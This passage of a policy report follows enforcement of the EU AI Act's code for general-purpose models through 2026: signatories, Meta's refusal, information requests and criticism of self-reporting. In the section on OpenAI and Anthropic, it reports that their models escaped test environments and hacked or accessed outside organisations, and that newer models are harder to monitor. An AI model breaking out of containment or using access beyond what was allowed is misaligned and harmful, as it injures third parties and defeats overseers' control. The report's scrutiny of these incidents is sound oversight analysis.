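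There was also reason to think Meta's refusal would weaken the Code. Gustavo Gil Gasiola had warned of fragmentation if companies could choose among the chapters, and the problem was more serious when a developer of Meta's size chose none. Other companies might follow, and the AI Office would then have to judge each against different measures.

These views are partly compatible, because signing the Code can make little legal difference to a company while the officials who supervise that company still use the text as a guide.

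### Who stayed on the list

No large developer followed Meta in rejecting the Code. The number of signatories fell in 2026 only because small firms disappeared from the list.

| Copy of the Commission's list | Signatories of the whole Code | Changes since the previous copy |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 26 | |
| April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA and re-inventa added; Re-AuditIA gone |
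| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta added; eight small firms gone |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | None |

The eight firms were Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. The European Commission page saved in April does not mention a taskforce that began work at the end of January, so its list of signatories may date from before April. The firms could therefore have left at any time in the first seven months of 2026.

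Neither the European Commission nor the firms seem to have published a reason. The firms may have withdrawn before enforcement began, or the Commission may have removed companies that had no general-purpose model. But the Commission lets "potential future" providers sign, and two other small firms, Dweve and Open Hippo, were still listed in September.

The departures did the Code very little harm. All 16 original signatories with a known model or a large technology business were still on the European Commission's list in September 2026. xAI was still listed for one chapter, and Meta was still absent.

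This is only weak evidence against the prediction that Meta's refusal would start an exodus, because the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, so staying on the list placed little burden on a company. The important developers that had stayed out still did not sign, and the best-known newcomer was Black Forest Labs.

### The year before enforcement

The European Commission said in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models "have signed and are implementing" the Code. It did not name these providers or say how many had not signed. It said the AI Office's first choice would be "technical compliance dialogues", in which the Office discusses with a provider how the provider assesses and reduces systemic risks. The Office would keep its formal powers for cases in which these talks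 were not enough.

Signatories also gained their own forum, the Signatory Taskforce, on 30 January 2026, and most have joined it, according to Werner (2026) in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. The AI Office chairs it and must convene it at least once a year. Members discuss how to apply the Code's commitments in practice, consider new research, and may comment on guidance the AI Office is preparing. The taskforce is modelled on a similar one for the EU's code on disinformation.

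The Taskforce is a modest reason to consider signing more than a formality. Members can influence how the AI Office interprets the Code's vaguer terms. Meta cannot join without signing the Code, yet the AI Office may still compare Meta's measures with the Code as members have helped to interpret it. The advantage is limited because the Taskforce does not replace public consultations and one meeting a year gives members little influence.

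Signing did not make the large companies forthcoming, however. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* described several major developers as slow to disclose their training data. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an AI Office official said in March that some smaller providers had been open but larger ones hesitated to share information, including the mandatory summary of training content. The official named no companies, but nearly all the large American and European developers had signed, so some of the hesitant ones were probably signatories.

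No chapter of the Code covers that summary, so a company could keep every commitment in the Code and still break the law by not publishing the summary. On this point, Hasselbalch was right that the Act matters more than signing the Code.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers about three weeks after receiving them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used the powers "this week". An AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), says the Commission announced the requests on 1 September. The later dates are probably those of interviews and announcements.

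Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the EU sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv gives that figure for the questions about copyright. Some, but not all, developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety and security.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, told Euractiv that some developers received no safety questions because the Commission had already been talking closely with them for months. The copyright questions, she said, went to companies that had not published the form on training data or had not answered informal enquiries. She did not mention whether a company had signed the Code. By her account, a signatory that ignored the AI Office's emails would receive a formal request, while a non-signatory that had cooperated might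 not.

If more than 30 separate companies received requests, at least nine were outside the Code, because the September list has only 22 names, including xAI. That fits the Commission's warning in 2025 that non-signatories might face more requests, but it doesn't show that the Commission singled them out. Many more companies develop general-purpose models than have signed the Code, so even a random selection would include some non-signatories.

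Virkkunen's description of the safety questions suggests that the Code was already serving as a yardstick. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, monitor its use after release, and handle safety recommendations from outsiders. It also asked how much access they give to external evaluators, who are required by the Code's safety chapter but not by the Act.

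The Commission's question about external evaluation does not amount to a requirement, and it may have gone only to signatories. Mätzler, a lawyer whose company represents model providers before the EU authorities, goes further, arguing that the requests show the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If so, the Office is asking for slightly more than the Act, which does not hold non-signatories to the Code's chapters. This is one practitioner's interpretation, though Mätzler has first-hand experience of the supervision.

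The Star describes a request as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. The Commission is not accusing a company of anything by sending one. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request if a company does not reply, and a company that ignores both risks a fine.

The Commission did not name the companies that received requests, and it is not public whether Meta or xAI were among them. Euractiv asked Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. Meta has no code commitments for the AI Office to check, and xAI must show separately that it respects copyright law. Both would therefore be natural recipients, but this is only an inference.

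### OpenAI and Anthropic under scrutiny

OpenAI and Anthropic, the only recipients known by name, both signed the whole Code. Each had disclosed a serious incident in July 2026. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests meant to keep them away from real systems.

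Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 9 October the Commission also convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise it on the Act. According to the Commission, the panel discussed loss of control over models, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI systems that improve themselves.

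In November, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission may open formal investigations next. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 6 December 2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said these could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Under rules in force since 10 August, a company facing proceedings has the right to see the file and to answer preliminary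 findings in writing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Lawyers therefore doubted in October that the AI Office could act on them. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The dispute is about when a provider's duties begin. If they begin only when a model reaches the market, they may not apply to an escape from a laboratory, regardless of the damage it does.

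The Code cannot settle that question. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess the risk of losing control of a model, so both companies had promised to consider the kind of event that then occurred. But breaking a commitment is not in itself grounds for a fine, and a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to conduct the Act exempts.

Signing the Code does not protect a company from formal questions and probably won't prevent an investigation after a serious incident, but it could still reduce a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic could also cite the Commission's promise of leniency in the first year, since both disclosed their incidents before that year ended. However, the promise was about unfinished implementation, not models that attack other organisations.

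It is unknown whether a company outside the Code would have fared worse. Meta would be the obvious comparison, since Borak lists it with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose models were involved in high-profile hacking incidents, but nothing about its treatment is public. No known case yet supports the prediction that non-signatories would face more inspections, and the two best-documented cases concern signatories.

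### Meta's signature of a different code

In July 2026 Meta signed a different voluntary EU code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Reinisch (2026), Meta's vice-president for public policy in Europe, wrote in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that the decision reflected an approach to labelling that Meta had announced in February 2024. Reinisch also mentioned a demonstration tool that checks whether an image came from Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had similarly explained their signing of the general-purpose Code in 2025 by saying that it built on what they already did.

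The two codes have similar names but concern different duties, so this need not be a change of mind. The labelling code supports Article 50 of the Act, which requires companies to mark content that AI has generated or altered. It does not cover model documentation, copyright policy for training, or systemic risk. PPC Land writes that a company can reject one code and accept the other "without contradiction".

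Other companies have also treated signing the two codes as separate decisions. Amazon and IBM signed the whole general-purpose Code, but in November 2026 neither they nor xAI were on the European Commission's list of signatories to the labelling code. That list had 266 organisations, including Lufthansa, Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania. Meta signed only the labelling code's section for companies that provide AI systems, not the one for organisations that use them.

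Meta may have found the labelling code easier to accept because the measures were closer to its existing practice, or its relations with the Commission may have improved, but Meta has not said which.

Meta also does not seem to have explained publicly how it complies with the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission expects non-signatories to explain their measures to the AI Office but does not require them to publish the explanation. Meta may have given the AI Office a full gap analysis or very little. Until Meta or the AI Office says more, outsiders cannot tell whether complying without signing is harder than signing, easier or about the same.

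### Reliance on companies' own declarations

The same problem affects the signatories to a lesser degree, because the AI Office depends on them for most of what it knows. In November 2026, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, criticised this dependence in an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them.

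According to Uuk, whose newsletter the Future of Life Institute publishes, the letter argued that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. It asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in evaluations. It also called for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, and said the Commission should be ready to go beyond requesting information and run its own evaluations, impose fines and remove models from the market.

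Providers must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing a model whose training will use more computing power than the Act's threshold for systemic risk. A company that undercounts this computing power could avoid all the duties under Article 55, and the Safety and Security chapter would then not apply to it. There is no public evidence that any company has done this, but the AI Office would have difficulty finding out without access to the company's records.

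The criticism is somewhat too broad when applied to the Code, because the safety chapter requires external evaluators to check companies' own claims. This check is imperfect, since the company appoints the evaluators and may sometimes go ahead without them. Companies that did not sign have not promised even this, so verification is at least as urgent for Meta as for the signatories.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence for the letter. The public learned of them because the companies disclosed them, and the AI Office then found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. A company that did not disclose a similar incident might have escaped notice.

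The Commission has started to build other sources of information. When enforcement began, it opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models and want to report a provider, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can also demand access to a model and test it with help from independent experts. The staff for this work is small. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety.
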